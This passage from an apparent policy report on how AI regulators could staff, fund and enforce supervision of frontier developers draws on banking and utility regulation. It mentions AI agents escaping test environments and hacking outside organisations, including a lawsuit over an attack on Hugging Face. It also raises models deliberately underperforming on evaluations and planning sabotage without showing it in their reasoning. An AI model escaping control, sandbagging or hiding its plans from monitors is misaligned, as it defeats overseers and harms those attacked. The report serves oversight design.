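That comparison is too harsh, because not every provider of a general-purpose model needs close supervision. If the safety unit concentrated on 15 developers, the upper end of the working estimate of how many firms would be covered, it would have 2.4 people per developer. With ten developers it would have 3.6, still fewer than METR has inside Anthropic.

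The ratios are also accurate only if officials work full-time on model providers. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (May 2026), Christoph warned that amendments then before the EU's legislators would add to the office's work. The office now also oversees AI products whose provider built the underlying model, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. This work, such as checking a chatbot's labelling, leaves officials less time for developers' unreleased models.

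AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech commentary, predicts that with 36 officials the office will act selectively, mostly on complaints. The August requests are evidence against this, since the office wrote to every recipient at about the same time. Reading the answers is also manageable. If three officials needed two weeks for each of 30 replies, the work would take 180 person-weeks, or five weeks for the whole unit. The same staff would find it much harder to follow even ten of those companies throughout the year, with meetings, examinations and checks on whether they had corrected their weaknesses.

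### How many would be enough?

Pour Demain, a European think tank, concluded that the AI Office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate. According to Christoph, the think tank recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. AI Founders reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts have since sent the Commission an open letter asking for the same number. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone.

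With ten developers, 160 people would come to 16 per developer, within the Federal Reserve's range. With 15 developers there would be just under 11 each, and with 30 little more than five. Pour Demain's recommendation would more than double the present staff, but it would match the scale of a large bank's supervision only if the number of closely supervised firms stayed near ten. The 160 would also have to include managers, lawyers and people who write guidance, whereas the Federal Reserve's 15 to 20 were all assigned to one firm.

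### American offices and the British institute

The number of people New York's oversight office needs under the amended RAISE Act depends on what the Department of Financial Services wants it to do. If eight large developers filed on the normal schedule, the office would receive 32 summaries of internal-use risk and an average of four disclosure statements a year, plus any incident reports. It must also write an annual report, starting in 2028. A handful of capable officials could manage that. Bank-style teams for the same eight companies would take 120 to 160 people.

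In California, the work falls to the Office of Emergency Services, the attorney general and the Department of Technology, all of which mainly do other things. SB 53 does not require any of them to assign an official to a particular developer, so it creates no staff-to-firm ratio to measure.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its testers could help a supervisor judge a developer's evaluations. But the centre cannot order a company to do anything, so counting its staff as supervisors would overstate American capacity.

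Britain's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It was about twice the size of the EU's AI Office at the time, but Britain had no comparable law for it to enforce.

### Pay and scarce skills

A regulator can have the money for 15 posts and still fail to find 15 people who can do the work. Transformer found AI Office jobs advertised at between $55,000 and $120,000 in 2025, with low taxes for EU staff. Technical employees at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, said in Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* (2025) that regulators need "some real experts, in order to understand what companies are telling them".

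The AI Office in Brussels has had trouble hiring for reasons besides pay. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office could employ only EU citizens and faced political pressure to balance nationalities, which shrank an already small pool of candidates. The British institute could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles and pay them more than a typical civil servant. It also started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two members of the AI Office moved to the institute in 2025.

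Governments also compete with each other for these people. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that Brussels and the EU's member states are building oversight teams at the same time, and finds an especially acute shortage of experts in AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. If California, New York and Illinois each recruited a full team to supervise the same ten developers, they would worsen the shortage without learning three times as much as a single team would.

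One answer is to share specialists across developers. A biologist who can judge whether a model helps with a dangerous pathogen might need only five weeks a year at each developer, so could cover ten with little time to spare. An official who knows how one company approves its releases is harder to share, because that knowledge is of little use at other companies. A regulator with ten assigned staff for each of ten developers and 40 shared specialists would employ 140 people. It would have far fewer assigned staff per firm than the Federal Reserve, but its supervision might be as good or better if it chose the right specialists.

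This is also an argument for centralising supervision. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* makes this argument when discussing Poland's planned AI regulator, and compares it to the case for consolidating financial supervisors when governments cannot match private salaries. The Polish plan adds representatives of other regulators to the board so that the central body does not lose touch with particular industries. After budget pressure, a draft from February 2026 placed the board's support staff inside the digital ministry.

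The AI Office also uses outside help that its head count doesn't include. In July 2025 it invited bids for €9 million of technical support in assessing and monitoring systemic risks (Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels*). If a specialist costs €200,000 a year, that would pay for 15 people for three years. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office and national authorities, as the European Commission announced in August 2026. These arrangements bring in skills that the office would struggle to hire, but they are less useful for learning how a particular developer makes decisions, because a contractor may leave just as the work becomes familiar.

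### Who pays for supervision

Banks already pay for much of their own supervision. The Comptroller of the Currency covers nearly all its costs by charging the banks it oversees, and the European Central Bank collects an annual fee that rises with a bank's size and risk. New York's Department of Financial Services also charges the banks and insurers it regulates, and the RAISE Act extends this method to frontier AI developers.

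A large frontier developer that fails to pay its pro rata share of New York's costs, or to file its disclosure statement, can be penalized $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than a tenth of one percent of revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. But a company would save nothing by refusing to pay. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that it would still owe the original charge, and Davis Polk notes that the department can add fees and costs.

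The charge depends on the kind of supervision as well as the number of firms. Some costs are shared, such as a computer system or a biologist who works across all the developers. Others are specific to each firm, mainly the salaries of its assigned team. If the firms split the bill equally, each pays the cost of one team plus the shared costs divided by the number of firms.

Suppose each official costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and equipment. A small office with 20 people who mostly read filings would cost $5 million a year. Close supervision, with 40 specialists shared across developers and ten people assigned to each one, would cost $10 million a year plus $2.5 million per developer.

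| Large developers | Yearly charge per firm, office of 20 | Yearly charge per firm, close supervision | Total staff, close supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1 million | $4.5 million | 90 |
| 10 | $500,000 | $3.5 million | 140 |
| 20 | $250,000 | $3 million | 240 |

If the small office goes from supervising five developers to 20, each firm's charge falls by three quarters, but the available staff also fall from four per firm to one. Under close supervision, each firm still has a full team of supervisors, so the charge falls much less. When firms leave the list, those that remain pay more because fewer firms split the shared costs.

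An equal split would be hardest on the smallest companies. A charge of $3.5 million is 0.7 percent of revenue for a developer that has just passed $500 million, and less than 0.02 percent for one with $20 billion. If the department instead divided the bill in proportion to revenue among nine developers with $20 billion each and one with $600 million, the smallest would pay about $116,000 and the others about $3.9 million each. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold pay nothing under either method, though officials still have to read their incident reports.

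The leading developers could afford much more than this. If the regulator paid its assigned staff enough to compete with AI companies, at a cost of $1 million each per year, a team of ten would cost $10 million a year, or 0.05 percent of a company's revenue if it earned $20 billion. Public pay rules would be a bigger obstacle than the developers' ability to pay. Recruitment would also limit how far close supervision could expand. In the example, supervising 20 large developers instead of ten lowers each company's charge by $500,000, but the regulator has to find 100 more qualified people.

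## What can a regulator learn by comparing ten firms?

A regulator that cannot recruit a full team for every developer can still ask them all the same question. Suppose one developer reports that its staff take four days to investigate an alarm about an unreleased model. An official who read only that answer could not easily tell whether four days is slow. If the other nine take less than a day, the official can see that it is slow and call that developer first.

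### Horizontal examinations and stress tests

Bank supervisors call this kind of review a horizontal examination. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle*, which describes how it supervises the largest American banks, defines this as an examination of two or more firms that focuses on one area. A single team may examine every firm, or the team assigned to each firm may work from a shared set of questions. A single team is more likely to apply the same standard to every firm, but the assigned teams understand their firms better. Some examinations combine the two. Before the findings go to a bank, a group of experienced supervisors reviews them, often by comparing similar problems at several firms.

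The Federal Reserve may examine a firm alone when an activity matters less at other firms and supervisors already know the range of practice in the industry. Outsiders know little about how AI developers monitor internal use or decide to stop a training run. A new AI regulator would therefore probably learn most from horizontal examinations in its first few years.

In *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (2025), Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, defends these reviews on the grounds that financial risks change faster than regulations do. Comparing banks can reveal a danger building up at several of them at once. It also helps officials treat banks consistently and makes it harder for one team to be lenient with the bank it knows best.

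The Federal Reserve has since cut back on horizontal reviews. In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, two of its senior officials, Guynn and Williams (2026), told supervisors of large banks to stop conducting them unless a deputy director decides that a review's benefits outweigh its costs. The law firm Orrick (2026) reported in June that Barr had listed the reduction in these reviews among the ways supervision had weakened. Both sides have a point. A horizontal review takes up employees' time at every firm, including those with nothing wrong, but with ten firms the total time is modest.

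The annual stress test is the most standardised comparison of banks. In 2026 the Federal Reserve applied the same hypothetical recession to 32 large banks and estimated each bank's revenue, losses and capital over nine quarters (Federal Reserve, 2026). The test measures capital, which is mainly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, as a percentage of risk-adjusted assets. For the 32 banks together, this percentage fell from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent. The lowest point for individual banks ranged from 6.7 percent at First Citizens to 32.2 percent at Charles Schwab, according to *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*.

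These results also show how easily a comparison can mislead. Synchrony would lose 20.7 percent of its loans in the imaginary recession, and Schwab only 0.7 percent. Synchrony specialises in credit cards, so its higher losses do not mean it is worse at lending. Across all the banks, the Federal Reserve expected losses of 17.1 percent on credit cards but 1.5 percent on ordinary domestic mortgages. Comparing only card loans is fairer, and those losses ranged from 9.5 percent at American Express to 22.7 percent at Goldman Sachs. Even this difference partly reflects the kinds of customers each bank has.

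An AI regulator could copy the method by running one test on every developer's best model. For example, the same testers would check whether each model can help a novice make a pathogen, using the same tasks, tools and number of attempts. Developers now design many of these tests themselves, so a low score may mean that a model is less dangerous or that its developer tried less hard to bring out what it can do. The regulator would have to change the tasks regularly, as the Federal Reserve changes its hypothetical recession, or developers could train their models to do badly on them.

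### Yardstick competition

Comparison can also give firms a reason to improve. Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) sets out the theory for local monopolies such as water companies. A regulator does not know how cheaply a monopoly could operate. If the regulator sets a price that covers whatever the company spends, the company gains nothing by spending less.

Shleifer's solution is to set each company's price at the average unit cost of the other companies. The company's own cost is not part of that average, so it cannot raise its price by wasting money.

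Suppose three similar companies each spend £100 per household, and each may charge the average cost of the other two, which is also £100. The first cuts its costs to £80. Its price stays at £100 because the other two have not changed, so it keeps £20 per household. The price for each of the others falls to £90, the average of £80 and £100, and they lose £10 per household until they cut their own costs. In Shleifer's full model, each company also receives a payment equal to the average amount that the others invested in cutting costs. Every company then does best by investing until another pound of investment would save only a pound of operating costs, which is what a fully informed regulator would have ordered. The regulator must, however, be willing to let an inefficient company lose money, because companies that expect a rescue no longer have this incentive to cut costs.

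The same formula could set safety targets. A regulator might require each of ten developers to investigate alarms as quickly as the other nine do on average. If one developer cut its time from four days to one, the target for each of the others would fall by a third of a day.

But speed is a poor measure of safety. A developer could meet the target by closing alarms without investigating them properly, whereas a water company that meets a cost target has at least kept its costs down. Relative targets also discourage cooperation, because a developer that told its rivals about a better way to investigate alarms would make its own target harder to meet. So a regulator should probably use comparisons to decide where to investigate, and attach automatic rewards or penalties to very few of them.

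Yardstick competition fails if the companies collude. In the example, all three could agree to keep spending £100, and the formula would keep allowing them £100. Ten companies can reach such an agreement much more easily than a thousand can, and they may not even need one. If each developer can see that the others are doing little about a risk, it can also do little without looking worse than they do.

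The theory also assumes that companies are alike, or that the regulator can adjust for their differences. A water company in a hilly region has to pump water uphill, so its costs would look excessive beside those of a company on flat land. Shleifer suggests estimating how much such features affect costs, then comparing each company's costs with those predicted for a company in its circumstances. But with only ten companies, the regulator can reliably make very few adjustments. A statistical model with an average and the effects of four features has to estimate five numbers from ten observations, and one unusual company could change the results considerably.

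AI developers differ at least as much as water companies. Some sell mainly to businesses and others to the public, some release their model weights, and some earn a hundred times as much as others. A regulator comparing ten developers could not statistically separate the effects of all these differences, so it would have to rely on the judgment of officials who know the firms.

### The price of losing a comparator

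Ofwat, the economic regulator of water companies in England and Wales, has used comparisons of this kind to set prices. When the government privatised the industry in 1989, Ofwat had ten large regional companies that supplied water and removed sewage, and a larger number of small companies that only supplied water. A merger between water companies can leave Ofwat with less information, so British law requires the competition authority to consider whether a large merger would damage Ofwat's ability to make comparisons.

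In 1996 Wessex Water and Severn Trent each tried to buy South West Water. Either deal would have cut the number of large water companies from ten to nine. The Monopolies and Mergers Commission advised against both, largely because the regulator, Ofwat, would have had one fewer company to compare, and the government blocked them. But in 2007 the competition authority allowed two small companies, South East Water and Mid Kent Water, to merge. It found some harm to Ofwat's comparisons but accepted a one-off price cut for customers as compensation.

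To put a value on a comparator, Ofwat estimated how its price controls would change without that company. One of the two effects is a loss of precision. With ten companies, each has nine comparators, and after a merger each has eight. If the companies' costs are independent and vary around the same average with variance σ², the variance of the comparators' mean rises from σ²/9 to σ²/8, an increase of 12.5 percent. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, rises by about 6 percent. If costs typically differ from the average by £12 per household, the error in the benchmark would rise from £4.00 to £4.24.

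The other effect depends on which company disappears. Suppose nine comparators have an average annual cost of £100 per household, and the cheapest costs £82. If that company disappears, the average rises to £102.25. A company serving two million households could then collect an extra £4.5 million a year, although nobody's costs have changed. The 12.5 percent figure can therefore understate the damage from losing an unusually good company.

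In some later cases the buyer promised to report the acquired company's figures separately. This preserves the data but not the two companies' independence, because managers with the same owner may choose the same methods. Likewise, if one frontier developer bought another, the regulator could still ask for two sets of answers, but it would no longer see what two rival companies had decided.

### Published comparisons of AI developers

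Several organisations already compare developers, mostly from public documents. The broadest recent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the evidence against absolute standards, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades in each area, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A), and then averaged the six areas.

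| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

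"Existential safety" refers to a company's preparations for controlling AI systems at least as capable as people. Anthropic's lead over Mistral is too large to be an accident of grading. Small gaps, such as the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, mean little because the experts could choose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within an area.

The scores measure openness as well as safety. The institute sent each company a survey, and only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned it. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. An outsider cannot tell how much of that fall reflects worse practices and how much missing answers. One indicator records whether a company completed the survey, and another whether it endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute acknowledges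 that it could not verify the companies' claims, and that it could not compare their spending on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. A regulator with the power to demand and check records could fill these gaps.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures only how much developers disclose about their models. Its researchers, many of them at Stanford University, score companies out of 100. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power and how people used their models after release.

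Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the researchers updated the indicators for the first time since 2023. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, which changed the set of companies being averaged. Meta's drop from 60 to 31 cannot be due to the new companies, but some of it could be due to the updated indicators. To measure change, a regulator would need to keep a core set of questions the same and report separately on the firms that answered them both times.

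The transparency index also includes firms that are hard to compare. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that four companies selling mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points, on average, as the other nine for disclosing how they built their models. Business customers may demand this information, or these companies may have less to hide from competitors. IBM had the highest overall score, 95, followed by Writer with 72 (AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*). Yet METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists IBM among the companies that had promised a safety framework but had not published one for severe risks. IBM could lead the index and still be missing from a comparison of safety frameworks because the two cover different subjects.

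METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It identifies what the frameworks have in common but does not grade the companies. The frameworks generally explain how each company will test its models for severe risks, secure information, limit how people can use a model, and hold itself to its plan. Sixteen companies promised such documents at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later, so the comparison leaves out eight of the twenty.

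Reading the frameworks together can show a regulator what is normal and which company has left something out, but not whether the companies follow them. The frameworks also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's framework from February to May 2026, and another after that. An official comparing ten companies would have to pick a date and use the version each company had in force that day.

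### The European Union's first information requests

The AI Office's letters of 24 August 2026 are the closest any public authority has come to a horizontal examination of AI developers. The European Commission had already used the approach under a different law, the Digital Services Act, when it sent information requests to 17 online platforms and search engines at once in January 2024, including TikTok, YouTube and Amazon's store (Reuters' *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024)).

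The AI Office headed its letters "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, thought they were less simple than the heading suggested. *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask providers for documents and information. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it if it still does not reply.

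The AI Office can use one provider's answer to test another's. Suppose a developer says it cannot let outside evaluators read its models' raw reasoning without exposing trade secrets. If a rival already allows this under a confidentiality agreement, the AI Office can ask why the same agreement would not work. A vague answer is also easier to recognise beside a precise one. If six companies say how many employees can copy their model weights and a seventh only describes its access controls as "robust", the AI Office has reason to ask the seventh for a number. The full set of answers would also show the AI Office current practice, which it needs to know before it can write realistic guidance.

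These advantages depend on asking every company. Virkkunen explained that the Commission left some providers out of the safety request because it had already been in close contact with them. The more than 30 copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Both choices make sense for filling gaps in the Commission's knowledge, but they weaken the comparison. The copyright answers come mostly from companies that had fallen behind, so they cannot show what a typical company does. To compare providers on safety, officials would have to arrange what they learned in earlier conversations under the same questions they sent to the others.

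These conversations are likely to continue, since the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with individual providers as a first tool of choice. The dialogues help officials understand one company, but two officials talking to two developers may ask different questions. The Commission could make firms easier to compare by adding a few identical questions to every dialogue. This would suit the AI Office if, as Borak (2026) expected in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, it prioritizes problems widespread among all providers, such as safety and security.

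In October 2026 the Commission demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about the risks of their models, after AI systems carried out cyberattacks (Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026)). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the cases, in which AI agents hacked outside organisations, raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Officials can compare how the two companies detected and stopped their agents. But with only two cases, they cannot tell whether these developers have weaker controls than others or were more likely to notice and report what happened.

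### How little ten clean records prove

Ten firms produce too few accident records for a regulator to find the safest firm by comparing them. Suppose all ten go a year without a serious accident. If each firm has the same chance p of having one in a given year, and an accident at one firm doesn't affect the chances at another, the probability of ten clean records is (1 − p)^10.

If each firm had a 26 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that all ten had none. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a year without accidents therefore rules out only rates above about 26 percent per firm, so the true rate could be one serious accident per firm every four years. The same calculation for ten thousand chemical sites gives an upper limit of about 0.03 percent, or one accident per site every 3,300 years.

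Waiting helps only a little. Five clean years at ten firms would lower the limit to about 6 percent if the risk stayed the same. The risk would probably change, because the developers would have replaced their models many times by then.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Developers use similar training methods, buy similar chips and hire each other's employees. If their systems had the same weakness, one attacker might exploit it at all ten. In the extreme case, where either every firm has an accident or none does, ten clean records provide no more evidence than one, and the upper limit is 95 percent. Chemical sites are not fully independent either, especially those with the same owner, but thousands of sites under different managers still provide far more evidence.

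Accident records are even worse at ranking firms. If one developer had a 5 percent chance of an accident each year and another had a 20 percent chance, both would have a clean record in 76 percent of years. A regulator would do better to count more frequent events, such as monitoring alarms, blocked attacks on model weights, or cases in which an AI agent exceeded its permissions. But a developer that looks harder will find more of these events, so officials would need to compare the quality of the monitoring before they compared the counts.

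### Flaws that every firm shares

Horizontal examinations help a regulator find the firm that differs from the others, but they are much less useful when all the firms have made the same mistake. If all ten developers relied on reading their models' written reasoning to detect sabotage, an examination might reveal that one of them read too little of it, but someone would have to test the method itself to discover that the models could plan sabotage without writing it down.

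This is a realistic concern. Experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel questioned the industry's reliance on monitoring models' reasoning and on research into their inner workings, because "detection is not prevention". The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development unilaterally if a model approached a danger limit. For some of them, a pause now depends on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. The companies could have done this without any agreement, since each has less reason to keep a promise that would slow it down once its rivals have abandoned theirs. A regulator that compared only these four in July would have found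 no outlier on this point.

Under Shleifer's formula, each company would have to match the average score of the others in the Future of Life Institute's index. Anthropic's target would be 1.10, a D, so it could let its safety practices deteriorate badly and still pass. Requiring every company to match the best one would be stricter, but the best overall grade was only a C+, and no company did better than a D+ on existential safety. That rule would also discourage the leader from improving further if the leader expected the regulator to turn every improvement into a new requirement.

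Guynn and Williams instruct bank examiners conducting a horizontal review to measure each bank against the supervisor's own expectations, not against the best practice in the group. That instruction would be useful here. Each bank also receives a confidential comparison with the others. Stress tests similarly measure each bank against a minimum capital requirement, so all 32 banks could fall below it in the same imaginary recession. The test would then show that the whole industry was weak, even if the ranking of the banks had not changed.

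An AI regulator would need an equivalent minimum, such as the share of simulated attempts to steal model weights that every developer must stop. California's law does not set one. An official there could compare all the developers' frameworks and show that one was weaker than the rest, but would have no legal standard for deciding that all of them were too weak.

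## Is the law cheaper to enforce against ten firms?

California has not set a minimum standard for the security of model weights. To set one, officials would have to study past attacks, consult the developers, choose the minimum and defend it in court. This work would cost money before the standard protected anything. Officials would then have to find out which developers fell short and get them to improve. Having only a few firms to supervise affects the cost of each of these tasks differently.

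### Detailed rules and general standards

A law can contain a detailed rule, such as "stop at least 95 percent of simulated attempts to steal model weights", or a general standard, such as "take reasonable care to protect model weights". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares the costs of the two. A rule usually costs more to create, because someone must work out its content in advance. A standard usually costs more to use, because each firm has to guess what it requires and officials or judges have to decide whether the firm guessed correctly.

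The argument reduces to a short formula. Suppose a detailed rule costs F to write and r to apply to each firm. A general standard costs almost nothing to write and s to apply to each firm, where s is larger than r. With n firms, the rule costs F + rn and the standard costs sn, so the standard is cheaper when

n < F / (s − r).

If the rule costs $20 million to write and $0.1 million per firm to apply, and the standard costs $1.5 million per firm, the two cost the same at about 14 firms. For ten developers, the standard would cost $15 million and the rule $21 million. For 12,000 chemical sites, the standard would cost $18 billion and the rule about $1.2 billion, which helps explain why safety law for large industries is so detailed.

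However, frequent releases can cancel the advantage of having few firms, because n is the number of decisions. A developer that releases three models a year may need three decisions, so ten such developers could need 30 a year. If each decision cost as much as before, the standard would cost $45 million in the first year and the rule only $23 million.

The result also depends on how long the rule lasts. At 30 decisions a year, the regulator passes the break-even point of 14 decisions in a little under six months. A deadline for reporting incidents could easily stay useful for longer, but a rule that names a particular test for dangerous biological knowledge might not, because the next generation of models could make the test obsolete.

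Repeat decisions should also cost less if the same officials make them, because they already know the developer's security team and have read its earlier evidence. If the first decision about a developer in a year costs $1.5 million and the next two cost $0.3 million each, the standard would cost $21 million for all 30 decisions, slightly less than the rule. Assigning staff to one firm can therefore make a general standard affordable, provided they stay long enough to decide more than one case.

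Kaplow also asks whether people know what the law requires before they act. Firms are more likely to comply with a rule they can look up than with a standard that a judge will interpret later. Under a general standard, a developer might learn that its monitoring was inadequate only after its agents had attacked another company. A regulator with ten firms can reduce this problem by telling each one, before a release, what it would consider reasonable.

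*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) recommends much the same sequence as Wills: high-level principles and close supervision first, then probably more detailed law as safety practices mature. In the formula, F is high now because nobody is sure what a good rule would contain, and the regulator may soon have to incur it again.

The same paper describes how to combine the two approaches. A compute threshold, a detailed rule that is cheap to apply, serves only as an initial filter. Developers above it must then assess their models' risks, and the results determine whether they have further duties. Regulators therefore make the expensive judgments about only a few firms.

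The American state laws follow neither model exactly. Each large developer writes its own framework, which moves much of the cost of writing rules from the government to the company but makes r higher than it would be under a single common rule.

### Safety cases

The safety case is a more demanding form of general standard. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore oil and gas platforms to write safety cases. An operator cannot run a platform until the regulator accepts its safety case.

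An AI developer might argue that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. It would support this claim with test results, evidence that the testers tried hard enough, and reasons to believe the model was not deliberately underperforming. The regulator would look for gaps in the argument. Nobody would need to write rules in advance for every kind of model, but experts would have to review every case.

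Suppose six specialists need five weeks to examine one safety case. Thirty releases a year would take 900 person-weeks, or a year's work for about 20 people. Examining 12,000 sites once would take 360,000 person-weeks, or a year's work for about 8,000 people. Safety cases therefore suit a law that covers few developers. They would suit it even better if developers had to submit a full case for a new generation of models but only describe the changes for a minor update.

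### Finding breaches

Having few firms to supervise helps a regulator most when it looks for breaches. An agency that can make 300 inspections a year could visit each of ten developers about once every 12 days. If it had to cover 12,000 sites, it would reach each one once every 40 years on average.

This difference affects how large a fine has to be. Suppose a firm saves $1 million by breaking the law for a year, and inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding the breach on each visit. If the visits are independent, inspectors who make 30 of them have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of finding it, and a fine of slightly more than $1 million would make the breach unprofitable on average. At a site with a 2.5 percent chance of being inspected that year, the chance of discovery is only 0.25 percent, and the fine would have to exceed $400 million.

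Real inspections are less independent of each other than this. If a developer keeps a log on a system that inspectors do not know about, they may be no more likely to find it on the thirtieth visit than on the first. A frontier developer also has much more to inspect than a single site. It may run thousands of experiments between visits, and an inspector can look closely at only a few.

California sued OpenAI over an attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If an inspector had asked OpenAI's managers about escaped agents before then, they could have truthfully said they knew of none. The inspector would have needed to test the monitoring system,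 for example by releasing a harmless agent from a test environment and timing how long the company took to notice.

The complaint also shows how a firm can make information hard to get even when officials know exactly whom to ask. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. But Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, after disclosing only 27 publicly. If these allegations are accurate, the state's demands for records roughly tripled the number of known incidents but did not produce the details needed to understand them.

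### Escalating sanctions

Once officials have found a breach, they usually want the firm to correct it, and a lawsuit is an expensive way to achieve that. In 1992 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a cheaper method, known as responsive regulation. They pictured the regulator's responses as a pyramid. Officials begin at the wide base with persuasion. If the firm does not cooperate, they move up to a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its withdrawal. They move back down if the firm reforms.

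The upper levels are meant to make the lower ones work. A firm that knows officials can suspend its licence has a reason to respond to a phone call, so most cases should end at the lower levels, where enforcement costs the regulator little.

The method depends on repeated dealings. An official can escalate after a broken promise only if they deal with the firm again, and a firm gains little by earning the trust of an official it will never see again. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite relates his approach to research on cooperation by John Scholz and Robert Axelrod, who studied games in which each player can reward or punish what the other did in the previous round.

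Suppose a developer would save $5 million by skipping a safety test but would lose the regulator's trust. Suppose also that this trust is worth $1 million to the developer at each later encounter, because trusted firms get faster answers and fewer demands for documents. If each encounter has a probability w of being followed by another, the expected number of later encounters is w/(1 − w). When w is 0.9, the developer can expect nine more, so skipping the test would cost it $9 million, which is more than it would save. When w is 0.1, it can expect only about a ninth of an encounter, so it would lose about $110,000 and skipping the test would be profitable.

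The example assumes that officials discover the breach and never trust the developer again. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend forgiving a firm that reforms. Forgiveness slightly weakens the deterrent against a first breach, but it gives a firm that has broken the law a reason to admit it and repair the damage.

Most regulators cannot count on meeting the same firm often. In *The iteration deficit in responsive regulation*, Braithwaite and Hong (2014) accept that this is a serious problem for responsive regulation, but think it affects other methods too. One of their remedies is to base officials at the most important firms, as the Australian Taxation Office has done by giving auditors desks at the headquarters of some large companies.

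Braithwaite and Hong report that when the American government placed full-time inspectors at coal mines with unusually high risks, those mines ended up with accident and death rates well below the national average. The inspectors probably helped. Some improvement was likely anyway, since a mine chosen after an exceptionally bad period will often do better in the next one, but chance alone would tend to bring such mines only back towards the average.

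The evidence for the method in general is weaker. *Responsive Regulation (5)* (2020), the last part of a research review, concludes that almost 30 years of work had produced no clear evidence that the method outperforms its alternatives. Braithwaite and Hong also acknowledge that nobody had tested one of its main economic claims, that settling most cases cooperatively lets a regulator cover more firms than routine prosecution would.

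The AI laws also omit some steps of the pyramid. In California, officials can talk to a developer and the attorney general can sue it, but SB 53 gives no agency the power to order a correction or delay a release. The European Commission can take more of the intermediate steps. It can request information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, impose a fine, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

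### Do regulators of few firms prosecute less?

The best direct evidence on how the number of firms affects enforcement is four decades old. For *Of Manners Gentle* (1986), Grabosky and Braithwaite interviewed senior officials at 96 Australian business regulators, in fields from food standards to mine safety. They counted the convictions each agency had obtained in the roughly three years to mid-1984.

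None of the nine agencies responsible for 50 or fewer companies had obtained any convictions. The median was 1 and 5.5 convictions in the two middle groups, and 30.5 among agencies responsible for more than 1,000 companies. Larger agencies obtained more convictions, but the link between the number of companies and convictions grew stronger when Grabosky and Braithwaite measured convictions per 100 staff.

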